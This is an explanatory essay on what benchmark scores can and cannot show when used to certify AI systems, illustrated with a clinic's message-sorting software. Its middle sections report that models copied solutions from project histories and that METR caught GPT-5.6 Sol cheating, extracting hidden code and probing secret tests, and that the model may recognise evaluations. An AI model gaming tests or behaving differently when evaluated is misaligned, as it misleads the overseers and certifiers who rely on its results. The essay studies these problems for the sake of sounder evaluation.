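# Using benchmarks to certify AI systems: what a test score can and cannot show about the cost of errors in use

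## What does a benchmark measure, and what does a certificate claim?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a system's answers or actions. The score is usually the share of items the system got right. The practice took its modern form in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, wanted to know whether the projects it paid for were making progress. To find out, it had teams build their systems on public data and then tested every system on data the teams had not seen (Freiesleben and Zezulka, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). Benchmarks have since become the main way machine-learning researchers judge a new method.

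A certificate is a statement, by a party entitled to make it, that a system meets a stated requirement for a stated use. Other people may rely on it without repeating the test. Aircraft and medical devices have certificates of this kind. With AI, a high score often ends up doing the same work. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers from the university's institute for human-centered AI, warns that people now take benchmark performance as a proxy for usefulness in the real world, often without enough evidence that the two go together. (A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters.)

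### A system that sorts patient messages

Suppose a clinic's patients send it messages through an online portal. Staff cannot read every message immediately, so the clinic wants software that marks each one urgent or routine, and nurses will open the urgent ones first. A system's intended use is the set of people, inputs, setting and decisions for which somebody approves it. Here, it covers this clinic's patients, the messages they type, a nursing team of a certain size, and the decision about whose message to read first.

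The software can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a routine message marked urgent, which wastes a few minutes of a nurse's time. A false negative is an urgent message marked routine, which leaves a sick person waiting. The number of each depends partly on the base rate, the share of incoming messages that really are urgent.

Researchers have tested systems on nearly this task. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a small language model assigned the right urgency to 81 per cent of the messages in a synthetic test set, in a design that leaves the decision to a human. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,569 messages, most of them from a medical advice forum on Reddit and several hundred from a US hospital. They avoided the labels "urgent" and "non-urgent"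 because clinicians of different specialties, experience and regions disagree about which messages deserve them. Instead, the system compares two messages at a time and has to pick the one that should come first. Even if it got every pair right, the clinic would still not know where to draw the line between its two piles.

Suppose the vendor of the clinic's software reports 81 per cent as well. That score describes the software's performance on a set of messages that somebody collected or wrote, and then labelled. Certifying the software for the clinic would mean claiming that patients there come to no unacceptable harm if nurses work through the messages in the order the software gives.

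### Improving a system and approving it

The vendor's engineers want a score to help them improve the software, and the clinic wants one to help it decide whether to adopt the software. The philosopher Michael Scriven named these two uses in a 1967 essay on school curricula, which appeared in German as *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (1972). An evaluation is formative when the results stay inside the institution developing the curriculum and help to improve it. It is summative when the results go to outsiders, such as school officials who must decide whether the finished curriculum is enough of an improvement on the alternatives to justify its price. Scriven thought education needed both. His example was a set of successful but racist primary-school reading books from the late 1950s, which schools dropped only after an unfavorable summative evaluation.

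The test itself can be the same in both cases. Clinton and Hattie (2024) stress this point in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven’s Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, repeating an old analogy in which evaluation is formative when the cook tastes the soup and summative when the guests taste it.

In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo applies the same distinction to AI. He argues that researchers who defend benchmarks and policy people who attack them are mostly talking about different uses of a score. The researchers want a compass, which only has to improve the search for better systems, while their critics want a certificate, which has to justify trust. In his view, the mistake is to take a score that was good enough to guide research and use it to certify a system without any new evidence.

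The two uses also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. If the vendor's engineers compare two versions of the software on a flawed benchmark and keep the worse one, they lose some weeks of work but can go back. They also picked the benchmark and decided to trust it. If the clinic installs the software because of the same flawed score, a patient's message about chest pain may be sorted into the routine pile. That patient had no part in the test and probably does not know there was one. Gatto and colleagues give two to three business days as an example of how long clinicians take to get through all their messages, so the message could go unread for about that long.

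Koyejo admits that the distinction is not sharp. Engineers who optimize for a benchmark can produce a product that later hurts people, although someone first has to decide to release it, and some approvals carry little risk. He also thinks regulators have a harder job than buyers. A clinic can try the software for a month and watch what happens, but a regulator often has to ask companies for evidence before anyone uses the system, and those companies will aim for whatever standard the rule sets.

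Koyejo's claim that formative work "runs fine on a rough signal" is hard to reconcile with Scriven's view. Clinton and Hattie report that Scriven thought a sloppy formative evaluation was likely to send a project in the wrong direction, and that he wanted formative and summative evaluation to be equally rigorous. How rough a signal the builders can tolerate presumably depends on how soon they notice a mistake and how much work it wastes, though they bear most of the consequences either way.

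### Ranking and level

An engineer choosing between two versions needs to know how they rank, while the clinic needs to know how many messages in a hundred will go wrong. A well-known image recognition experiment showed that a benchmark can be reliable for one of these purposes but not the other.

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs used to test whether a system can name the object in each one. By 2019, researchers had been tuning systems against the same test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from a similar period on the photo site Flickr and hired online workers to check them under the original instructions. Then they ran a decade's worth of models on both tests.

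Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. The ranking changed little. The model that had been first came third, the one that had been fourth came first, and AlexNet, an early neural network, stayed at number 64. A straight line fitted the results well, with new accuracy equal to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points.

Chance cannot explain a drop of that size, since a test of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point. Overfitting to the old test also seems an unlikely cause. It should have hurt the latest models most, because they had the most tuning behind them, but better models lost slightly less accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their old levels.

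A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a statistical bias in how the replication had matched old and new images for quality. After they measured again and corrected for it, only about 3.6 (± 1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Much of the drop was therefore not due to the models. But a score of 83 per cent can't be read as a fact about the system alone, because a detail in how careful researchers picked photographs had moved the figure by several points.

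Language models show a similar pattern. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a model reword each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks in five ways, then tested 34 language models on the reworded questions. The models' scores dropped significantly, but their ranking stayed fairly stable.

But both of these experiments changed the test only a little. When the task itself changes, the ranking can change too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on tests of common sense with rankings on downstream tasks. Models typically moved six or seven places, and the top threes of the two lists had little overlap.

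*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can forecast the effects of changes at companies. Its ranking of 12 models agreed closely with their ranking on real changes, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. It placed the better forecaster higher in 89 per cent of pairs, compared with 60 per cent for a popular leaderboard based on users' preferences, which is only slightly better than chance. But the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and the correlation falls to 0.73 without two changes at US banks. Even a ranking therefore needs separate evidence that it holds for the intended use, and 12 models provide only limited evidence.

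### What practitioners do with scores

People who work with benchmarks seem to know most of this already. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 of them in the United States in September 2024: eight from research, eight from product and three from policy. All 19 used scores to compare models. Koyejo co-wrote the paper, and his essay relies on its results.

Bad scores influenced decisions more than good ones. When a score dropped, engineers looked for the bug, and one research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that can end a project. A good score seldom led to a model's release. One software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark. Another person in the field said he gets "very nervous" when people propose doing so.

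The researchers were the most satisfied with benchmarks. A method that does not beat the benchmark is hard to publish, and many of them counted a higher score as success. Product and policy people wanted to know whether a better model was good enough, and even benchmarks they had built in-house for a specific task often did not help them decide. One engineer described a legal benchmark on which every model scores between about 70 and 80. Those scores alone do not show whether a firm should rely on the models or wait for 95 or 99, or how a human would score. A doctoral student who worked on medical models had found that multiple-choice results did not carry over to the clinic.

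The researchers found these 19 people through contacts, recommendations and social media, so the sample cannot show how common these habits are. Few of the 19 had given up on benchmarks altogether, and their distrust does not prove that the scores mislead. But the lopsided way they use scores makes sense, because software that cannot sort clean test messages will probably not sort real ones, while software that can sort them has passed only one of several checks.

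### The inferences between a score and a certificate

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general point as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. They are concerned with construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality that people say it measures. In their view, assessing it means stating those assumptions and then looking for evidence for and against each. Stanford HAI similarly asks what the claim is, what the test covered, and whether the two match. Whoever signs a certificate for the clinic's software has to make five inferences.

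A benchmark score is an average over particular items, but the person signing the certificate wants to know performance on the task, which is the average over all items of that kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for treating the first as an estimate of the second: the test data are independent of the system (it did not train on them, for instance), they are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. The labels also have to be right. Gatto and colleagues had a language model infer most of their labels from clinicians' replies, so that a message counts as most urgent if the clinician sent the patient to the emergency department. This rule is sensible, but it produces a wrong label whenever the clinician misjudged the urgency.

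The next step is from the task to its purpose. The clinic sorts messages so that nobody comes to harm by waiting. The same benchmark includes only messages about symptoms that came on suddenly, which leaves out, for example, a refill request from someone who cannot safely miss a dose.

A benchmark measures the error rate, but a certificate also makes a claim about the error cost, meaning the loss that one error of a given kind causes to whoever bears it, including the cost of finding and correcting it. An error rate of 19 in 100 could mean 19 wasted glances by a nurse or 19 patients left waiting. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that officials may use a weather benchmark to choose a forecasting model only if its scores reflect what happens when people act on the forecasts.

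A certificate applies results from the tested cases to future ones. Next winter's messages will differ from last summer's, and some patients will learn which words get a quick answer. Even if nothing changes, the error rate in a finite test can be lower than the true rate by chance. A cautious signer therefore looks at the upper confidence bound, the highest error rate compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level.

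Certifying a system based on a test of the system alone requires an inference about how it will perform with its users. Nurses who trust the software may skim the routine pile, and those who have seen too many false alarms may stop hurrying for the urgent one. A benchmark that scores only the software's answers does not measure these changes in the nurses' behavior.

### Expected cost

What the clinic would most like to know is the expected cost of using the software. This is the sum, over kinds of error, of how often each occurs times what it costs:

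expected cost = (frequency₁ × cost₁) + (frequency₂ × cost₂) + …

For the message sorter there are two kinds of error, and the cost per message comes to

b × m × C(miss) + (1 − b) × a × C(false alarm)

where b is the base rate, m the share of urgent messages that the software marks routine, and a the share of routine messages that it marks urgent.

A benchmark with sound labels gives estimates of m and a if its makers report the two separately. It gives b only if the test messages are an unadjusted sample of those that arrive, and often they are not. The synthetic part of Gatto and colleagues' benchmark has ten messages at each of six levels of urgency, but emergencies are rare in a real patient portal. Suppose the software gets 19 per cent of urgent messages and 19 per cent of routine ones wrong, so that its accuracy is 81 per cent whatever the mix. On a test of 1,000 messages, half of them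 urgent, it makes 95 misses and 95 false alarms. In a clinic where 50 messages in 1,000 are urgent, it makes about 10 misses and 180 false alarms.

If the software can abstain by passing a message to a person unsorted, the sum must also include the time that person spends on it. Whether the software passes on the right messages depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the messages it gives a 10 per cent chance of being urgent should be urgent. A plain accuracy score doesn't measure calibration or the time people spend on unsorted messages.

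Testing on labelled messages, however extensive, cannot determine the two remaining terms, C(miss) and C(false alarm). The clinic can calculate C(false alarm) from its payroll. C(miss) depends on who wrote the message, how long it waited, and whether the vendor, the clinic or the patient calculates it.

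## Does the score show how well the system does the task?

The clinic's expected-cost formula needs two error rates, one for urgent messages and one for routine ones, and both have to come from a test. Even if sorting messages by urgency is exactly the job the clinic wants done, the vendor's 81 per cent may still misstate how well the software does it. The test may contain too few messages, or unusual ones, and some of its labels may be wrong. The test messages may have been in the software's training data, or the software may be able to score points without sorting messages by urgency.

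### How researchers build their tests

To find out how common such weaknesses are, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both a benchmark and a language model in the title or abstract. A small language model screened out all but 522 of these, and 29 human experts narrowed the rest to 445. For each paper, an expert then answered a fixed list of questions, such as how the researchers defined the ability they wanted to measure and where they got their test items.

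Most of the papers (78.2 per cent) defined the ability being tested, but almost half of those definitions concerned something that people define in several ways or cannot define clearly, such as harmlessness. Urgency also lacks a single clear definition.

The sampling was weaker. Only 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks drew any items at random from a defined set of possible items, and 7 per cent relied on random sampling alone. Another 12.3 per cent used only data already at hand, and a further 27 per cent used some. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

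Only 16 per cent of the papers used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test to compare results. In the rest, a reader can't easily tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck. Of all the papers, 53.4 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it measured.

These percentages are rough. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, the two reviewers agreed only moderately, with an average score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference. A paper without error bars may still report an accurate score, but its readers can't tell whether it does.

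### From one dataset to the task

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score by itself measures at best how a system performed on one dataset and one precisely specified problem. Judging from the score how well the system does the task takes further inferences, and they want the assumptions behind each one stated. One inference is from the test items to all items from the same source. Another is to other datasets for the same task, such as messages from a different hospital. A further inference, to the task in general, holds only if the test covers the kinds of case that matter and its scoring rule rewards good answers.

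They borrow the educational-testing theorist Michael Kane's comparison of such steps to the spans of a bridge. If one fails, the whole inference can fail, however solid the others are. For ImageNet, they find the first step fairly sound. The second mostly holds for rankings but fails for accuracy levels, which drop sharply on other collections of images. Similarly, a vendor could measure the software's accuracy on forum posts perfectly and still be wrong about its accuracy on the clinic's patients.

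The assumptions do not have to hold perfectly. If engineers have tuned their system against the same items for years, the score may still be a usable estimate, but its margin of error can be much larger, in which case the test needs more items. Freiesleben and Zezulka object to leaving the assumptions unexamined. A more ambitious claim rests on more assumptions, so evidence can undermine it in more ways.

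The ranking on a carefully designed test can also depend a good deal on chance. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used surveys of American families to predict how their teenagers' lives had turned out at age 15. The organizers scored the predictions on unreleased survey data, so no team could have tuned its model to the answers. When researchers redrew the test sample from the same data many times, a team other than the original winner came first in predicting school grades more than half the time. All the teams predicted poorly, so the exact order mattered little for the main finding, but it would have mattered to someone awarding a contract to the winner.

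### Two error bars for one score

The usual way to show the influence of chance is an error bar, a range around the score that is likely to contain the true value. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST numbered NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two possible true values. Benchmark accuracy is how well the system does on the exact items in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar items.

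Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so even benchmark accuracy is uncertain. Suppose the vendor runs the software ten times on each of the 100 messages in its test. The software sorts 72 messages correctly every time, gets 10 wrong every time, and gets the other 18 right half the time. Its average accuracy is 72 + 9 = 81 per cent.

Benchmark accuracy varies by chance only through the 18 messages on which the software's answer changes from run to run. Each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per run, and averaging over ten runs cuts that to 0.025. The standard error of the average is √(18 × 0.025) / 100, or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95 per cent error bar extends roughly twice that on either side, so benchmark accuracy lies between about 80 and 82 per cent.

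For generalized accuracy, the choice of messages is also a matter of chance. Another hundred might have included 14 messages that the software always gets wrong, or six. The standard error is now the standard deviation of the 100 message averages divided by the square root of 100, which is 0.34 / 10, or 3.4 percentage points. The error bar runs from about 74 to 88 per cent.

| Test | Error bar for these messages | Error bar for all similar messages |
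|---|---|---|
| 100 messages, 1 run each | ± 4.2 points | ± 7.7 points |
| 100 messages, 10 runs each | ± 1.3 points | ± 6.6 points |
| 100 messages, 1,000 runs each | ± 0.1 points | ± 6.5 points |
| 400 messages, 10 runs each | ± 0.7 points | ± 3.3 points |

A vendor with a fast computer can therefore shrink the first error bar almost to zero without learning much more about how the system will do on next week's messages. Only testing on more messages can show that. The clinic needs the second error bar because its patients will send different messages from those in the test.

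Evaluators often report one accuracy figure without deciding whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, the textbook formula (standard deviation over the square root of the number of items) gives a valid error bar for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues tried several methods on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On a science test, some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions, but their difference on the wider population of questions could have been due to chance.

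They also fitted a statistical model that jointly estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every language model. It narrows the second bar but requires more assumptions about the data. It also reveals patterns that an average hides. A group of models scored about 83 per cent on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and one about logical fallacies. The models tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but their answers to the same fallacy question varied more from run to run. A clinic could handle these two kinds of error differently, because running the software twice would expose some of the inconsistent errors but hardly any of the consistent ones.

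The wider error bar is valid only if the messages are a random sample of the population in question. If they came from Reddit, it applies only to Reddit messages. Bean and colleagues' figures suggest that few benchmark makers sample their items this way, so the true uncertainty is usually larger than even the wider bar shows. Working out how many items are needed to rule out a rare error is harder still.

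### Wrong answer keys

Neither bar allows for mistakes in the answer key. The right answer for a photograph is often unclear. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of ImageNet pictures could reasonably have more than one label, although each has only one. The organizers of the ImageNet competition compensated by giving each model five guesses, but this produces odd results. A model gets the point if it names the right breed of dog along with a tiger and a shovel, but not if it names two breeds closely related to the right one, plus the mailbox and street sign behind the dog.

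Code looks easier to grade, because a program either passes a test or fails it. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the project's code from before the repair, and has to write a repair. It gets the point only if its code passes all of a set of hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems from an older benchmark to screen out flawed ones.

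In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It took 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of these problems had serious faults. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair does not need. One set of tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

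The 59.4 per cent applies to the 138 problems, not to all 500, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. A perfect programmer without inside knowledge could then expect to score about 84 per cent, and a higher score would be suspicious. OpenAI also chose problems that a model tended to fail, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but will miss most tests that are too lenient.

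OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one as well. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In the audit, reported in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, classed 200 of them as broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), and engineers working five to a task classed 249 as broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

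This time, some tests rejected good repairs and others accepted incomplete ones. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 of the top score's 80 points came from tasks on which passing means little.

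OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures. But it also reported lenient tests, which raise its models' scores. The research institute Epoch AI also now marks the older benchmark as "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Items the system has seen before

A test is contaminated if its items or answers are in the system's training data. SWE-bench problems come from public projects that many AI developers use for training, so contamination was a risk from the start. OpenAI noticed it when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required an option that the problem description never mentioned. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that option.

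OpenAI then used another model to question three systems, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some problems. Google's system did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

A model's ability to recall a few test problems does not show how many points memory added to its score. The 31 problems would add about six points out of a hundred if the model solved them all in one attempt at the test and solved each only because it remembered it. Researchers can also estimate the effect by writing new problems of the same kind and measuring how far scores fall. Bean and colleagues report that scores on GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school mathematics problems, drop significantly on newly written questions, and they think contamination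 is the likely reason. A drop can have other causes, though, as the re-created ImageNet test showed.

Contamination and faulty keys make each other worse, because memorized answers help most on the faultiest items. When a hidden test checks for something the problem description leaves out, a model that has seen the answer has an advantage over one that has only understood the problem. OpenAI found evidence of this on SWE-bench Verified, where models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it.

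### Sensitivity to wording

Language models can also lose points because of how a question is worded, as Lunardi and colleagues found when they reworded multiple-choice questions. Bean and colleagues recommend that language-model tests ask the same question in several wordings, which they note a human exam has no reason to do. Otherwise the score measures performance on only one phrasing, and ten runs with that phrasing give a misleadingly narrow error bar. This matters a great deal in the clinic, because patients describe a tight chest in different words.

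The required form of the output can cause the same problem. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review (21.1 per cent) require answers in a fixed structure, which may itself be difficult to produce, and 81.3 per cent use exact matching for at least some of their scoring. Software that interprets a message correctly but replies "high priority" when the listed answer is "urgent" gets no credit. The score is then too low, and a clinic that relied on it might reject a good product.

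### When approval depends on the score

The problems described so far can arise without anyone wanting a wrong score, but when a sale or a licence depends on the score, someone has a reason to want it wrong. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, when discussing British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. People usually quote a shorter version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

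Suppose the clinic will buy only software that scores at least 90 per cent. The vendor can raise its score from 81 to 90 by making the software better at sorting messages. It can also train the software on thousands of messages in the style of the test, try different sets of instructions until one set happens to score well, or look for a weakness in the scoring. All of these raise the score, but only the first is sure to help patients as much as the score suggests. A vendor under pressure will be tempted by whichever costs least. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention a parallel in schools, where standardized tests can change what teachers teach.

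Goodhart's law has exceptions, and ImageNet seems to be one, since years of competition left little sign of overfitting. Apparently the easiest way to score higher was to build a better image recognizer. Whether pressure to score well makes a score unreliable seems to depend on whether there is an easier way to raise it than improving the system, and the makers of a certification test can't assume there isn't.

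A developer can raise a model's score without cheating by training it on many problems of the same type as the test's, but never on the test items themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this training on the test task, and their title says that it "confounds evaluation and emergence". Two models of equal general ability can score differently because only one has practised. This may be harmless for a narrow product, since the clinic wants a model that has practised sorting messages. It does harm when the test is meant to measure a broader ability. A model that has practised multiple-choice medical questions will do better on them, but the gain may not extend to patients, whose problems don't come with a list of possible answers.

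An AI agent, which carries out tasks in several steps on a computer, may find the shortcut itself. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A model can do this without being instructed to, because if training rewards passing the tests, copying an answer from an accessible folder is a successful strategy.

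### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the attempt showed how much such behavior can distort a measurement. METR reports results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

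METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained.

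METR normally counts a cheated attempt as a failure. Under that rule, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR leaves out cheated attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though the model and its attempts were the same in all three calculations. Each interval covers sampling variation under one scoring rule, not the effect of changing the rule, and the first interval does not include the 71-hour estimate.

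Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which METR cannot know. Counting it as success assumes that reading the answer is as good as working it out. Leaving the attempts out assumes the remaining tasks are representative, but doing so left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

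Which figure is cautious depends on what the approval is for. A company that wants to hire out programming work would use 11.3 hours or less, because it needs repairs that work. A regulator who wants to keep a model below some level of dangerous ability would worry about underestimating it, and marking every cheated attempt as a failure may make a powerful model look weaker than it is. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The other readings would put it far ahead of Opus.

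METR does not regard any of the three readings as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research work, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI progress. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its post, although it says the review changed none of its conclusions. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as honest success in all three readings.

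### Systems that recognize a test

A system can also pass by behaving differently during the test. The best-known precedent is Volkswagen. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software in its diesel cars that recognized an official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

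The test failed because the car's software could tell the test from ordinary driving. The laboratory's readings were accurate, the car really was clean on the rollers, and nobody had leaked any answers. Testing ten times as many cars in the same laboratory would have produced the same result with a smaller error bar. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.

An AI model may behave differently in tests than in use even if its developer did not plan it. Tests tend to resemble each other and differ from everyday use, and a model may pick up on that in training. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation it was in. That does not establish that the model behaved better because of it. The model cheated fairly openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring, because a developer that notices open misbehavior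 would probably also notice worse tendencies. METR says it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

That reasoning complicates things for anyone who issues certificates. A clean test result counts less in a system's favor if the system might recognize the test, and the testers can't tell from the result alone how much less.

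### What private and refreshed tests can fix

Better tests can solve several of these problems. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation program that hides its test data from model developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, this is meant to keep test items out of training data, where they would inflate the scores. The Fragile Families organizers protected their final data the same way. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some items and checking regularly for contamination, and they mention tests that generate new items automatically. OpenAI now favors tasks that experts write in private, with trained reviewers grading the solutions. It also points out that AI models have made it much cheaper to search thousands of items for mistakes.

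A vendor that has never seen the clinic's private test messages cannot have trained on them, and an audit can remove many of the wrong labels. If the clinic takes a random sample from its own archive, the wider of the two error bars also applies to its patients, at least until their messages change.

But secrecy makes some mistakes in a test harder to find. OpenAI could examine the SWE-bench tasks because it had the problem descriptions, the tests and the reference solutions. Outsiders can't do that with a sealed test, so the certifier would have to pay independent reviewers to examine it. Auditors can also miss faults or disagree about them. Three engineers had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified before six others found the faults, and on SWE-bench Pro the engineers and the AI agents agreed about the kind of fault in only 74 per cent of cases.

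If a clinic refreshes its test with new messages, a pass mark of 90 per cent may set quite a different standard this year than it did last year. The ImageNet replication showed that even a careful copy of a test can be harder than the original. To find out how the two sets of messages compare, the clinic would have to run some systems on both.

Keeping the test items secret does not stop a vendor from practising the type of task, since the vendor has to know what the software is supposed to do. It also does not stop information from leaking through the scores. A vendor that may submit twenty versions and keep the best will partly be selecting for luck on those particular messages. The certifier can limit the number of attempts, or use each set of messages only once, which requires collecting more.

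The hardest problem to remove is that the system may recognize the test, because it can detect that it is being tested whatever items the test contains. Making the test look more like ordinary use should help, but the certifier will not know whether the resemblance is close enough. As with Volkswagen, comparing behavior under test with behavior in use is a more direct check. METR argues that finding out whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in a traditional test before release.

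## Does the tested task stand for what the organisation wants?

Suppose the clinic has fixed everything that a better test can fix. Its test messages are a random sample from its own archive, the vendor has never seen them, and experienced nurses have checked every label. The score is then a sound estimate of how often the software agrees with the labels. But the clinic wants nobody to be harmed by waiting, and somebody had to turn that aim into a label of "urgent" or "routine" for each message.

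### From a purpose to a score

Passi and Barocas (2019) describe in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* how a company made this kind of translation. One of them worked for six months as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce group, where they studied a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collects the details of people with bad credit who want to finance a car, and sells these "leads" to dealers. Its project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

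The staff first had to decide what makes a lead good. Some judged leads by salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether a particular dealer would finance the person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had financed, so the team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in those decisions. CarCorp had a score range for about a tenth of its leads. The business analysts then pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improves a person's chances of getting financing. The task became predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500, although the project's original aim was to keep dealers happy.

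The project failed even at that, because too many leads fell in the range from 476 to 525, where the models could separate them little better than a coin flip. If the models had reached 95 per cent accuracy, that figure would have been correct, but a dealer who relied on it would still have been accepting three substitutions. Financing stood in for quality, past decisions for financing, and a credit score for past decisions. Small losses at each step compound. If each measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, and the errors at each step are independent, the last measure has a correlation of only 0.51 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) with the first.

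In most tests, the organisation's aim requires a decision, and that decision depends on a target variable, the quantity the system has to predict. Each test case has a label, the recorded value that counts as the right answer. A metric then turns the matches and mismatches between predictions and labels into a score.

| | CarCorp | A hospital's extra-care program | The clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep dealers as customers | Help the patients who would gain most | No harm from waiting |
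| Decision | Which leads to send to a dealer | Whom to enroll | Which message to read first |
| Target variable | Credit score above 500 | Next year's medical spending | Urgency |
| Label | Score range from a business partner | Total on insurance claims | What the clinician did in reply |
| Metric | Share classified correctly | Accuracy of predicted spending | Share sorted correctly |

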